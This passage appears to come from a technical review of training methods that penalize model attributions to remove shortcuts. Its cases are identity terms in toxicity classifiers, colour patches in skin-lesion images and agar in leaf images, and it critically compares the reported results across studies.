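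They tried powers of ten for λ and chose 10⁶, which gave the highest F1 on held-out comments. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged comments that are toxic, and recall, the share of toxic comments that get flagged.) This penalty is very strong: the unpenalized network's average attribution of 0.272 to "gay" would add about 74,000 to the loss, and even an attribution of 0.001 would add 1. They ended up with a strong penalty even though the held-out comments had the same skew as the training data, which could have favoured a weak one.

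### Testing with templates

To test for reliance on identity terms, Dixon and colleagues wrote sentence templates, such as "I am ..." and "I hate all ...", and filled each one with terms from a list of 51. This produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Within a template only the identity term changes, so any difference in the network's scores must come from that term.

They summarize the differences by comparing the false-positive rate for each term t with the overall rate:

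false-positive gap = Σₜ |FPR − FPRₜ|.

If a network wrongly flags 90 percent of the harmless sentences about one group and none of those about two others, the overall rate is 0.3 and the gap is 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.2. The false-negative gap is the same sum for toxic sentences the network misses. A network can have a gap of zero and still give wrong answers, for example by flagging everything, so the AUC matters too.

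Liu and Avci used these templates to compare their penalty with two simpler methods. One replaces every identity term with the same special token, and the other gives ten times the weight to training comments that contain identity terms. They also tried fine-tuning a trained network with the penalty for a few epochs. The results are averages over five runs.

| Training method | F1, all real comments | F1, real comments with identity terms | AUC, templates | False-positive gap | False-negative gap |
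|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | .728 | .692 | .885 | 2.77 | 3.51 |
| Extra weight | .739 | .704 | .850 | 2.90 | 3.06 |
| Replacement with one token | .607 | .528 | .930 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Penalty | .752 | .697 | .952 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Penalty, fine-tuning only | .720 | .660 | .925 | 0.00 | 0.19 |

The penalty almost eliminated both gaps. "I am gay" now scored 0.141 and "I am straight" 0.144, so the network's predictions changed along with its attributions. Extra weight made the template AUC worse, probably because it emphasized the same skewed comments. The extra weight also raised the average attribution of "gay" from 0.272 to 0.353.

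Replacement removes the gaps because it turns every version of a template into the same sentence. Liu and Avci suggest that it has a low F1 on real comments because it loses useful information about the identity terms, but that can explain only part of the loss. Replacement lowered accuracy by 2.1 percentage points on comments with identity terms and by 1.6 points on all comments. Unless nearly all comments contain an identity term, accuracy must also have fallen on comments that replacement leaves unchanged. Something else about training probably made this network worse, so the comparison may exaggerate the harm from replacing words.

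The penalty's gain in F1 is also hard to interpret. F1 rose by 0.024 on all comments but by only 0.005 on those with identity terms, where the penalty acts. Choosing λ by F1 may also have given the penalized network an advantage. The AUC on comments with identity terms rose from 0.910 to 0.949, which is better evidence that the penalty helped on real text.

The ordinary network may have been an unusually weak baseline. Dixon and colleagues trained an ordinary network on the same source of comments, and its template AUC was already .952, equal to the penalized network's. The two studies may have used different lists of terms, so the numbers are only roughly comparable. Dixon and colleagues corrected the skew in the training data by adding 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the overrepresented terms. This reduced the false-positive gap by 29 percent and the false-negative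 gap by 16 percent, while adding random passages reduced neither. The attribution penalty removed far more of the gap in its own experiment.

The penalty also changed how the network represents the words. The words with embeddings closest to "gay" were mostly swear words in the ordinary network, but in the penalized network the closest embedding was that of the padding token used to fill up short comments. The embeddings changed even though the penalty's gradient did not reach them directly.

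### What the templates miss

Most templates are only a few words long, so the identity term makes up much of the sentence. A network can rely heavily on "gay" in "I am gay" and much less on it in a paragraph with many other cues. The templates also test the same kind of listed terms that the method penalizes. A name, a place of worship or a dialect can indicate identity without any listed word, and a network might rely on these cues instead. Liu and Avci acknowledge that the list has the weaknesses of any blacklist and that the templates may reflect their writers' biases.

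Real comments avoid some of these problems. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) introduced a large test set of real comments in which crowd workers marked references to identity. These comments are more varied than templates, but comments about different groups also differ in content, so a difference in error rates between groups is weaker evidence that a model relies on the identity term, unless researchers also swap the terms.

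### Raising the attribution of toxic words

Liu and Avci also used the same loss to raise attributions. They set the target to 1 for a list of toxic words and trained on small samples of the data. With 5 percent of the comments, the average attribution of "moron" rose from 0.002 to 0.462. Test accuracy improved by a large margin with 1 or 5 percent of the data, but the benefit shrank with larger samples, which had enough comments for the network to learn the words without the added loss.

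The network usually can't reach a target attribution of 1. Its output is a probability, so by completeness the attributions in a comment can't add up to more than 1. If a comment has two toxic words and no other word has a negative attribution, the closest the network can get is 0.5 for each. The target therefore serves to increase attributions to the listed words rather than to estimate how much they should matter.

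On the smallest samples, a simple rule that flagged any comment containing a listed word was more accurate than both networks. The networks overtook it only with more data.

### Occlusion penalties in BERT

In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) tried to build a classifier that uses identity terms in context instead of ignoring them. They fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained transformer, on posts from Gab, a social network with a lot of hate speech, and on sentences from the white supremacist forum Stormfront. They picked 25 group identifiers from the most influential words in a linear classifier and penalized BERT's squared attributions to them.

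Their simplest attribution is occlusion. It hides word w in the text x and records the change in the hate score s, which is the model's raw score for "hate" minus its score for "not hate":

φ(w) = s(x) − s(x without w).

The second attribution, sampling and occlusion, averages this difference over versions of the text in which a language model has rewritten the words near w. Both attributions need only forward passes, so training needs no second derivatives. Training took about 2.5 times as long as ordinary training with the first attribution and about 4 times as long with the second.

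The averaging matters when a word is hateful only in combination with others. Suppose a model gives a post a hate score of 2 if the post contains both a group name and a dehumanizing word, and 0 otherwise. In a post with both, hiding the group name lowers the score by 2, so the occlusion penalty is 2² = 4. If only one in five rewritten contexts contains a dehumanizing word, sampling and occlusion gives the group name an attribution of 0.4 and a penalty of 0.16. This method therefore penalizes the model only slightly for using the combination, while a model that scored every mention of the group at 2 would still get a penalty of 4.

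To measure false positives, Kennedy and colleagues collected 12,500 New York Times articles containing the identifiers and assumed none were hate speech. They compared the penalties with deleting the identifiers from all training and test posts. Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, later repeated most of the experiment. The table shows the results, in percent, for models trained on Gab.

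| Training method | F1 on Gab, Kennedy and colleagues | F1 on Gab, Purohit and colleagues | News accuracy, Kennedy and colleagues | News accuracy, Purohit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9 | 60.1 | 77.8 | 70.5 |
| Identifiers deleted | 63.4 | 57.8 | 89.8 | 84.4 |
| Occlusion penalty | 64.1 | 56.5 | 89.4 | 90.2 |
| Sampling and occlusion, weak penalty | 69.5 | 64.2 | 83.2 | 74.6 |
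| Sampling and occlusion, strong penalty | 66.7 | – | 90.1 | – |

In the original results, the occlusion penalty did about as well as deleting the identity terms. The strong penalty with sampling matched deletion on the news articles and had an F1 more than 3 points higher on Gab. This fits the reasoning behind sampling, since a model will miss some hate speech if its input doesn't show who a post is about. Deletion lowered recall from 66.8 to 60.1 percent, while the strong penalty raised it slightly to 69.4 percent, so the penalized model was not just flagging fewer posts.

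The replication supports part of this. Purohit and colleagues got lower scores than the original for nearly every method, but the weak penalty again had the highest F1 and improved news accuracy by about 4 points. They state that they could not confirm its advantage in recall over deletion, but their table shows recall of 66.2 percent for the penalty and 56.0 percent for deletion. They also state that the improvement on news held up for Stormfront, but their table shows news accuracy falling from 91.9 percent without the penalty to 90.9 percent with it. They did not test the strong penalty on Gab, the setting with the clearest advantage over deletion.

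The news articles are real text, but they can only be used to detect false positives, and nobody swapped the identifiers in them. Kennedy and colleagues also found that words such as "poisoned" and "blamed" became more important after training, while "muslim" and "jews" became less important. They measured importance with the same attribution that the penalty acts on, so this finding adds little to the accuracy results.

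### Swapping identities in real comments

In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) replaced the words for one group with those for another in real comments and measured how far the probability of the predicted label moved. Swapping racial terms changed this probability by an average of 3.6 percentage points in fine-tuned BERT models. That is small next to the 83-point difference between "I am gay" and "I am straight", although the models and groups also differ.

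A penalty on the integrated gradients of racial terms slightly reduced reliance on those terms, lowering the average change from 3.6 to 3.0 points. Accuracy fell from 79.0 to 78.4 percent. The difference in false-negative rates between groups shrank from 8.9 to 2.1, but the difference in false-positive rates grew from 1.0 to 3.3, even though Wang and colleagues tuned the penalty separately for each measure.

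Changing the training data had a larger effect on reliance. Adding copies of the training comments with the identities swapped and the labels unchanged reduced the average change from 3.2 to 0.5 points, but raised the difference in false-negative rates from 10.0 to 18.5. A penalty on the gradient multiplied by the input reduced the average change to about 1.5 on its own, and to 0.001 when combined with the swapped copies. Wang and colleagues don't report accuracy for the combination, though, and a model that gave every comment the same score would also be unaffected by swaps.

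They also tested whether a penalty on a few words carries over to others. For gender, they penalized only pronouns such as "he" and "her" but measured fairness with 222 words for each gender. This worked about as well as penalizing the full list. The result makes incomplete lists less of a concern, but it doesn't extend to dialect or other indirect signs of identity.

Their results also showed that average attribution to identity terms was an unreliable guide to which of several models changed least when those terms were swapped. Swapping the terms in a validation set was more reliable and often took less computation. Within a single penalized model, occlusion and the size of the gradients could still identify predictions that depended on identity. Integrated gradients became less useful for this after training with gradient-based penalties, and attention scores became less useful after training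 with penalties on attention.

Several recent methods supervise attention directly. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) trains attention to match words that annotators marked. It reports 2.4 times better explainability than existing methods but describes the method's fairness only as competitive, so the explanations improved more clearly than the treatment of different groups.

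### When the identity term matters

Liu and Avci acknowledge that their classifier will disregard an identity term even when someone uses it as an insult. Ignoring these terms is a more basic problem in hate speech detection, because common definitions of hate speech require an attack on a protected group. HateCheck, a set of test sentences for hate speech classifiers, labels "You are human garbage" as not hateful because the insult targets no such group. A classifier that follows this definition has to consider whether a post names a group, but it should treat every group the same way.

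A zero target on integrated gradients can penalize a model that treats all groups alike. Suppose a model gives "I hate ..." a score of 0.9 with any group's name and 0.1 with the name left blank. Swapping groups doesn't change the score, but against the blank baseline the name has an attribution of 0.8, which the penalty pushes towards zero. A better baseline would be the same sentence with another group's name. All the other words then match the baseline and get zero attribution, so by completeness the name's attribution is f(x) − f(x′), where f is the model's score, x the sentence and x′ the baseline. This is the effect of the swap, and in this example it is zero, as it should be. Training could penalize that difference directly, without computing an attribution.

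Current language models can also make the opposite error and give a group too little protection. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, filled 421 HateCheck templates with seven groups and tested four models on them, including DeepSeek Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. All four had a balanced accuracy above 95 percent, but two missed hateful sentences about women more often than the same sentences about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. In their stated reasons, the models often described an attack on women as personal dislike of an individual. Adding a definition that explicitly covered sex did not significantly reduce the gap.

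Wang and Song tested prompts, not attribution penalties, but their results show what an attribution penalty would have to achieve in hate speech detection. Reducing the attribution of every group name to zero could close the gap between groups by making the models miss attacks on all of them equally. To close it properly, the models must recognize women as a group in the sentences where they already recognize other groups.

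Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves, are harder still. Of the 13 harmless sentences about Black people that GLM wrongly flagged, 8 contained them. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), whether annotators wanted a post containing such a slur flagged often depended on whether they assumed its author belonged to the group. Perspective API, an automated scoring service, gives the post the same score regardless of who wrote it. Penalizing attributions to these words can't teach a classifier to distinguish in-group use from other uses if the text doesn't reveal who wrote it.

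## Skin lesions with coloured patches: penalizing contextual decomposition

The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) runs a public archive of skin-lesion photographs that researchers use to train cancer classifiers. Some photographs show an oval coloured patch, a colour calibration chart, next to the lesion. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* (Nauta, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) found patches in 8,973 of 19,298 benign images (46 percent) and in none of 2,506 malignant ones. A network can therefore learn that a patch means the lesion is harmless, and may then miss a cancer photographed next to a patch.

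A coloured patch has no bearing on whether a skin lesion is cancer, so its attribution should be zero, unlike that of an identity term, which can affect whether a comment is hateful. Rieger and colleagues pushed the patch's attribution toward zero by penalizing the score that contextual decomposition gave it.

### Two running sums

Contextual decomposition splits every layer's output into two parts that add up to it, β for a chosen group of features and γ for everything else. At the input, β contains the chosen features and γ contains the rest. The group's score is the value of β at the last layer.

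Singh, Ha and Yu (2021), in *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks*, give the rules for common layers. For a linear layer with weights W and bias b, the new parts are

β′ = Wβ + b · |Wβ| / (|Wβ| + |Wγ|),
γ′ = Wγ + b · |Wγ| / (|Wβ| + |Wγ|).

Each part goes through the weights separately, and the two share the bias in proportion to their sizes. For a ReLU, the rules are

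β′ = ReLU(β),
γ′ = ReLU(β + γ) − ReLU(β).

The chosen group goes through the ReLU as if it were alone, and γ′ gets whatever is left of the output.

Suppose a unit that contributes to the "benign" score computes ReLU(x₁ + 3x₂ − 2), where x₁ is the smoothness of the lesion's border and x₂ is the brightness of the patch. If both are 1 and the patch is the chosen group, the weighted inputs are 3 for the patch and 1 for the lesion, so contextual decomposition assigns three quarters of the bias to the patch. The patch's contribution is then β = 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, and the lesion's is γ = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Both are positive, so the ReLU leaves them unchanged, and they add up to the output of 2. The score of 1.5 somewhat understates the unit's reliance on the patch, because blacking out the patch would lower the output from 2 to 0.

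The score can also completely miss the model's reliance on the patch. Suppose another unit that contributes to the "malignant" score computes ReLU(3x₁ − x₂), where x₁ now measures how irregular the border is. With both inputs at 1, the output is 2. For the patch, β is −1 before the ReLU and 0 after it. Blacking out the patch would raise the output from 2 to 3, but because the patch's score is 0, penalizing it has no effect on this unit.

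### Groups and interactions

The explanation loss of Rieger and colleagues is

λ Σᵢ Σ_S |β(xᵢ, S) − tᵢ,S|,

where S runs over the chosen groups of features in image i, and tᵢ,S is the target for each group. Before comparing the scores with the targets, they put them on a probability scale with a softmax.

Since S can be any group, the loss can also target interactions. An interaction is a combined group's score minus the sum of its parts' scores. In the "malignant" unit, the lesion alone scores 3, the patch alone 0 and the two together 2, so the interaction is 2 − 3 − 0 = −1. Penalizing the interaction would discourage reliance on the patch that the patch's own score doesn't show. Input gradients give one number per feature, with no separate number for a combination.

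An experiment with coloured digits used this flexibility. Each digit had its own colour in the training set, and the test set inverted the colours. A single pixel shows the colour of a digit but not its shape, so Rieger and colleagues penalized the scores of randomly sampled single pixels but not those of larger groups. Test accuracy rose from 0.2 to 31.0 percent, though the network still relied heavily on colour. Accuracy stayed at 0.2 percent with a penalty on input gradients and reached 10.0 percent with one on expected gradients, which is no better than giving the same answer every time. Rieger and colleagues acknowledge that converting the images to greyscale would solve the colour problem. On Decoy MNIST, where the shortcut is separate from the digit, penalizing single-pixel scores gave an accuracy of 97.2 percent.

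They also used the loss to increase the importance of a feature. The COMPAS dataset contains records of criminal defendants, and the task is to predict who will reoffend within two years. The unpenalized network wrongly flagged 47 percent of the black defendants who did not reoffend and 22 percent of the white ones. Hiding race from the network changed these rates only to 44 and 23 percent, because other features, such as age, also differ between the groups. Training the network to give more importance to race and its interactions lowered the rates to 39 and 20 percent, though the rate for black defendants was still almost twice the rate for white defendants. Accuracy rose from 67.8 to 68.8 percent.

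For text, they planted words in film-review sentences so that each word appeared with only one sentiment in training. They then tested the networks on sentences without this pattern. With the penalty, accuracy rose from 56.6 to 75.4 percent for the planted words "text" and "video", and from 57.8 to 68.2 percent for "a" and "the". For "he" and "she", it rose from 64.2 to 78.0 percent on sentences containing those pronouns. Without the accuracy of a network trained on unaltered reviews for comparison, it isn't clear how much the networks still relied on the planted words.

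### Results on images with and without patches

Rieger and colleagues made the masks for the skin images automatically. A segmentation program divided each image into regions, and they marked the regions whose average colour was far from a typical Caucasian skin tone. Nauta and colleagues later found that some of these masks did not cover the whole patch, so part of the shortcut was not penalized.

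Rieger and colleagues trained only the last layers of a VGG-16 pretrained on ImageNet, set the target attribution for the patches to zero, and averaged the results over three runs.

| Training method | AUC, images without patches | F1, images without patches | AUC, all images | F1, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| No penalty, patched images left out of training | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
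| Input-gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

The new penalty did best in every column, but by a small margin. Leaving the patched images out of training achieved half of the penalty's gain in AUC on images without patches, and it doesn't require attributions or exact masks. But it discards almost half of the benign images, so the penalty has an advantage when data is scarce.

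The gradient penalty's low AUC is weak evidence against it. The penalty needed so much memory that Rieger and colleagues had to use batches of 16 images. They also had to use a very low learning rate, because training failed at higher ones, and could not search widely for better settings. They concluded that penalizing gradients impedes the learning of relevant features, but these limits on training could also explain the low AUC.

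Singh and colleagues later published different figures for this experiment. On images without patches, the AUC was 0.93 without a penalty, 0.76 with the gradient penalty and 0.95 with contextual decomposition. The methods rank in the same order as before, and contextual decomposition again gains 0.02 over no penalty, but the later version has no result for leaving the patched images out of training.

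Rieger and colleagues take the penalized network's higher AUC on all images as a sign that it generalizes better, but this AUC is weak evidence of how the network treats the patches. The network that never saw a patch in training also had a higher AUC on all images than on those without patches (0.93 against 0.88). Patched images may therefore be easy to classify for other reasons, such as showing the lesion at a smaller scale.

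### Cancers next to a patch

Neither test set in the table contains the dangerous case, a malignant lesion with a patch. On images without patches, a network can rank the lesions well even if a patch would change its answer. Rieger and colleagues also compared GradCAM heatmaps and saw less attribution on the patches after training with their penalty. GradCAM was not part of the loss, but its heatmaps don't measure how much a patch changes the prediction.

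Nauta and colleagues trained a VGG-16 with nearly the same settings and no penalty, then edited images to create the missing case of malignant lesions with patches. They cut patches out of benign photographs and pasted them into 361 malignant test images without covering the lesion. With the patches added, the network misdiagnosed significantly more cancers as benign. They also used an image-generation model to replace the patches in benign photographs with artificial skin, and the network's predictions showed that it had partly relied on the patches. To check whether the artificial skin itself changed the predictions, they used it to fill random ovals in images without patches.

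They replaced the patches in the training images with artificial skin and retrained the network, which they report produces an unbiased classifier. Like the penalty, this remedy needs masks, but it works with any network and training procedure. The pasting test would be a good comparison of the two remedies because it measures what each is meant to prevent.

Pasting a patch gives one before-and-after comparison per image. Penzel and Denzler (2025), in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, instead change a property in small steps and average the size of the resulting changes in output. This detects an effect that rises and then falls back, which a single comparison could miss. A score of 0.01 means the output moves by an average of one percentage point per step. They used the method to study skin-lesion classifiers, among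 other networks.

### Rulers and background skin

A network that ignores the patches may still use other shortcuts. Rieger and colleagues noticed that doctors often place a ruler next to a lesion they have diagnosed as cancer. In a rough count, 13 percent of the malignant images and 5 percent of the benign ones contained a ruler or other measure. Heatmaps suggested that both the penalized and the unpenalized network used these measures.

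Some cues may have no visible object to mask. *Unmasking Biases and Reliability Concerns in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026) trained networks on 20-by-20-pixel crops of ISIC images. Most of the crops showed only skin or a black background. On a version of the 2018 dataset with equal numbers of benign and malignant images, accuracy was about 63 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and was similar for crops from different parts of the image. Something about the photographs, perhaps the lighting or the camera, therefore differs between the classes, and masking the patch cannot remove that difference.

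### Smaller networks and more missed cancers

In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues tested both penalties on the same dataset using a different network with four convolutional and three fully connected layers, trained from scratch. They reported accuracy separately for each kind of image. The last column below averages the accuracies for the two groups without patches, where the shortcut cannot help.

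| Training method | Benign, no patch (%) | Benign, patch (%) | Malignant (%) | Average without patches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 55.9 | 96.5 | 79.6 | 67.8 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 67.1 | 99.0 | 63.2 | 65.2 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 72.1 | 98.9 | 62.2 | 67.2 |
| Worst-group training | 72.4 | 63.2 | 64.1 | 68.3 |
| Altered patches plus gradient penalty | 69.6 | 98.8 | 70.4 | 70.0 |

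Both penalties made the network better at recognizing benign lesions without patches and worse at recognizing malignant lesions, and the average of the two accuracies did not improve. This pattern would also appear if the network had become more likely to answer "benign" in general. Accuracy on benign images with patches also rose slightly, but it should have stayed the same or fallen if the penalties had only removed the patch as evidence. However, the results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation for malignant images of 6.6 points without a penalty and 11.3 points with the gradient penalty.

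Worst-group training (Sagawa et al.) uses group labels instead of masks and concentrates on the group with the highest loss. It was the only method in the table that removed the advantage of patched benign images, although accuracy on those images varied by 14.8 points between runs. Combining the gradient penalty with training on altered patches gave the best average.

Heo and colleagues also tested directly whether networks trained with three of their own methods relied on the patches, by replacing the patches in benign images with the average colour. Accuracy on these images fell from 99.0 to 62.2 percent for a network trained on the most harmful alterations an algorithm could find. It fell from 98.5 to 81.6 percent for one trained against computed worst-case bounds, and from 99.6 to 82.5 percent for one trained with both those bounds and the gradient penalty. So all three networks still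 relied on the patches, even though their training aimed to make them insensitive to changes there. Heo and colleagues did not report this test for either penalty alone.

Ghitu and colleagues report newer results for a smaller network with three convolutional layers, though they did not test contextual decomposition. The gradient penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 51.7 to 63.0 percent but lowered average accuracy from 82.0 to 72.5 percent. Their best method, which also penalizes the gradient at randomly altered versions of the patch, reached 78.2 percent in the worst group and 87.3 percent on average. Another version, which uses guaranteed bounds on the gradient, reached 71.5 percent in the worst group and 85.4 percent on average.

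They also offer an explanation for the drop in average accuracy. They computed bounds on how much the input gradient could vary when the pixels of a region changed. Without a penalty, the bound was 0.42 for the patch and 0.45 for the rest of the image. With the gradient penalty, it was about 0.002 for both. Penalizing only the patch was supposed to leave the network sensitive to the lesion, but the penalty made it insensitive to both, so it learned poorly from either.

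### Why the studies disagree

Rieger and colleagues found that contextual decomposition was clearly better than the gradient penalty, but Heo and colleagues found that the two methods had similar worst-group accuracies, 60.9 and 60.2 percent. Heo and colleagues point to differences between the studies in the network and the metric.

A pretrained VGG-16 already has features for shapes and textures, so a penalty on its last layers may only have to shift weight from the patch to the lesion. A small network trained from scratch must learn what a cancer looks like from about 2,000 examples, and a penalty can interfere with that. The small network also gave the gradient penalty better training conditions because memory was less of a constraint.

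The metrics can disagree even for the same network. AUC depends only on how the network ranks the images, so it doesn't change if every score moves towards "benign", but accuracy on each class does. F1 does depend on the threshold between the two answers, but it can rise while the network misses more cancers. Suppose a clinic photographs 1,000 lesions without patches, 100 of them malignant, which is close to the share in the ISIC data. The accuracies that Heo and colleagues measured would then give:

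| Training method | Cancers missed | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 20 | 397 | 0.28 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 37 | 296 | 0.28 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 38 | 251 | 0.30 |

The contextual decomposition penalty raises the network's F1, although the network then misses almost twice as many cancers. Worst-group accuracy also improved in the experiment, because the worst group without the penalty was benign lesions without patches. Neither metric reflects that a false alarm may lead to an unnecessary biopsy, while a missed cancer may go untreated.

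In this example, the network trained with the contextual decomposition penalty avoids 146 false alarms but misses 17 more cancers. It is therefore the better choice only if missing a cancer is less than about 8 times as bad as a false alarm. For the gradient penalty, the limit is about 6. If only 10 of the 1,000 lesions were malignant, the limits would be about 92 and 68, so the choice also depends on how common cancer is among the patients.

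A clinic could also change either network's threshold to catch more cancers, so a fairer comparison would set each threshold to catch the same share of cancers, say 95 percent, and then count the false alarms. Pasting patches next to the cancers and testing again at the same thresholds would show how many cancers each network misses because of the shortcut.

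## Diseased leaves: human corrections and influence functions

The coloured patches in the skin-lesion photographs are easy to see, so researchers could mask them before training. In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) found a less obvious shortcut by examining a trained network's explanations. They then made a plant biologist's judgement of those explanations part of the training loss.

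### A shortcut in the agar

The researchers cut small discs from healthy sugar beet leaves and from leaves infected with Cercospora leaf spot, a fungal disease. They kept each disc on agar, a nutrient gel, and imaged it on five consecutive days. Of the 2,410 images, 1,906 show infected leaves, though only about half of the infected samples had visible spots.

The hyperspectral camera measured the brightness of each pixel at many wavelengths, including some in the infrared. A convolutional network trained on these images had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) of 99 percent. A VGG-16 given only three wavelengths, as in an ordinary colour photograph, reached 89 percent.

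The 99 percent accuracy looked suspicious for such a difficult task. GradCAM maps of the hyperspectral network highlighted the tissue of healthy leaves but the agar around infected ones, even when the disease spots were visible. Measurements confirmed that the agar under infected leaves reflected light differently from the agar under healthy leaves. This cue works only in the laboratory, because leaves in a field have no agar under them.

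### From an expert's mark to a penalty

Schramowski and colleagues propose a loop they call explanatory interactive learning:

1. The software picks an example, predicts its label and computes an explanation.
2. An expert checks both. If the label is wrong, the expert supplies the right one. If the label is right but the explanation highlights something irrelevant, the expert marks it.
3. The software turns the mark into a mask for an explanation loss, or into counterexamples, which are copies of the example with the marked part randomized and the label unchanged.
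4. The software retrains the network, and the loop repeats until the network is good enough or the budget runs out.

Counterexamples need no gradients, so they work with any kind of model. They help a linear model, for example, because it must put zero weight on the brightness of the agar to give the same score to two copies of an image that differ only in that brightness. On Fashion-MNIST with decoys, one counterexample per image raised test accuracy from 48 to 82 percent. Three raised it to 85 percent, the same as a penalty on input gradients.

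For the leaves, the researchers used a penalty and simulated the human feedback loop. The biologist decided from the explanations that the agar is never a valid reason for a prediction, and the researchers used masks to apply this one rule to every image. The loss follows Ross and colleagues, but it penalizes gradients at the last convolutional layer, which GradCAM also uses, instead of at the pixels.

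| Test images for the hyperspectral network | No penalty (%) | Penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99 | 95 |
| Agar replaced by the average value of the background | 81 | 87 |
| Agar replaced by the average value of whole images | 50 | 82 |

The penalty clearly reduced reliance on the agar. In the last row, the unpenalized network did no better than guessing. But the penalized network still used the agar to some extent, because otherwise its accuracy would be the same in all three rows. The measured benefit also depends heavily on the replacement value, since it is 6 points in one test and 32 in the other.

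After the model was trained with the penalty, its GradCAM maps highlighted only tissue, often the disease spots. These maps are weaker evidence than the accuracies, partly because the researchers chose λ by looking at them.

The correction did not fully work for the colour images. The researchers tried strengths from 0.1 to 1,000, but none gave acceptable maps in every run. They suggest that the hyperspectral network could stop relying on the agar more easily because infrared light separates healthy from infected tissue better than visible light does.

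### Do explanations affect trust?

The same paper reports a study with 106 participants, who watched a simulated AI learn to classify black-and-white images of 3 by 3 pixels. The AI's accuracy rose in stages from 50 to 100 percent. One group saw only the predictions and the correct labels. Another also saw explanations that came to match the correct rule, and a third saw explanations that came to match a wrong one.

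In the first two groups, people's trust that the AI had learned the correct rule rose with its accuracy. Trust did not rise significantly among people who saw wrong explanations, even though the AI's answers became perfect. Correct explanations did not significantly increase overall trust compared with no explanations.

The participants never corrected anything, so the study doesn't test whether correcting a model builds trust in it. It suggests that people judge a model partly by its explanations, so they may trust it too much if a penalty improves its explanations more than its behaviour.

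### Influence functions

Input gradients describe one fixed, trained network, while an influence function measures how that network would change if its training data were different. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) applied influence functions, a tool from robust statistics, to machine learning.

Let θ̂ be the trained parameters, L(z, θ̂) the loss on a training example z, and H the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss with respect to the parameters. Giving z a small extra weight ε changes the parameters by about

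−ε · H⁻¹ ∇θL(z, θ̂).

Changing the features of z by a small amount δ, with n training examples in total, changes them by about

−(1/n) · H⁻¹ ∇x∇θL(z, θ̂) · δ.

Multiplying either result by the gradient of the loss on a test example gives the change in that loss.

Suppose a model predicts wx with loss ½(wx − y)², and the training points (x, y) are (1, 1) and (1, 2). The best w is 1.5, and H is 1. For the second point, ∇θL is (wx − y)x = −0.5, so an extra weight of ε raises w by about 0.5ε. The derivative of ∇θL with respect to x is 2wx − y = 1. Moving the second point's x from 1 to 1.1 should change w by −½ × 1 × 0.1 = −0.05, to 1.45. Refitting the model gives 1.448.

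The estimates are much less reliable for deep networks, which violate the assumption that the loss is convex. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, note that existing estimates poorly predict the effect of removing an example and retraining. They find that most of the problems can be fixed, but that an example's influence fades as training continues.

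### Penalizing influence

Shao, Skryagin and colleagues (2021), in *Right for Better Reasons*, built a penalty from influence functions. They argued that input gradients are noisy and ignore how the model learned from its data, so a penalty that includes the learning process should correct a network faster and more thoroughly. They simplified the influence function by replacing H⁻¹ with the identity matrix and adding up the entries for all parameters. For feature d of example n, this gives

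sₙd = Σⱼ ∂²L/∂xₙd∂θⱼ.

They then multiplied this score by the input gradient gₙd that Ross and colleagues used:

penalty = λ Σₙ Σd (Aₙd · sₙd · gₙd)².

Without H⁻¹, the score sₙd describes how a change in the pixel would alter the example's next training step, because gradient descent moves each parameter in proportion to ∂L/∂θⱼ. It no longer estimates the effect on the trained network, which was the reason for using influence functions.

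The product also shares a weakness with the input gradient. In the toy X-ray, the tag's input gradient is zero at brightness 2, so this penalty is zero there too. The penalty can also be zero when the input gradient is large. In the line-fitting example, s = 2wx − y is zero for the second point when w = 1, although the prediction's slope is still 1.

The mask A can contain −1 for features that the network should favour, but the squaring in the printed formula gives −1 and 1 the same effect. The leaf masks contain both values, so the experiments presumably used a different formula.

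Training on sₙd requires third derivatives, but the sum over parameters keeps the computation manageable, much as in double backpropagation. On Decoy MNIST, training took 9 minutes, against 7 with the gradient penalty, and test accuracy improved in fewer epochs. However, the network was small, with hidden layers of only 10 and 5 units.

Shao and colleagues also tested a VGG-16 on the leaves and on photographs of horses and dogs, where many horse pictures have a source tag in the corner. They randomized either the part of each image the network should ignore or everything else.

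| Test images | No penalty (%) | Gradient penalty (%) | Influence penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves, background randomized | 50 | 54 | 62 |
| Leaves, tissue randomized | 70 | 54 | 51 |
| Horses and dogs, tag randomized | 71 | 81 | 84 |
| Horses and dogs, all but the tag randomized | 74 | 65 | 76 |

The influence penalty did better than the gradient penalty on the leaves. The network could no longer classify from the background alone, and it made some use of the tissue. But 62 percent is still low, perhaps partly because randomized backgrounds don't resemble anything in the training data.

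The results on the horse photographs are less encouraging. When only the tag was left intact, the network trained with the influence penalty was right 76 percent of the time, slightly more often than the one trained without it. The penalized network could therefore still use the tag, unless the randomized pixels carried some information, such as overall colour. Its saliency maps no longer highlighted the tag, so the penalty probably improved the network's explanations more than its behaviour.

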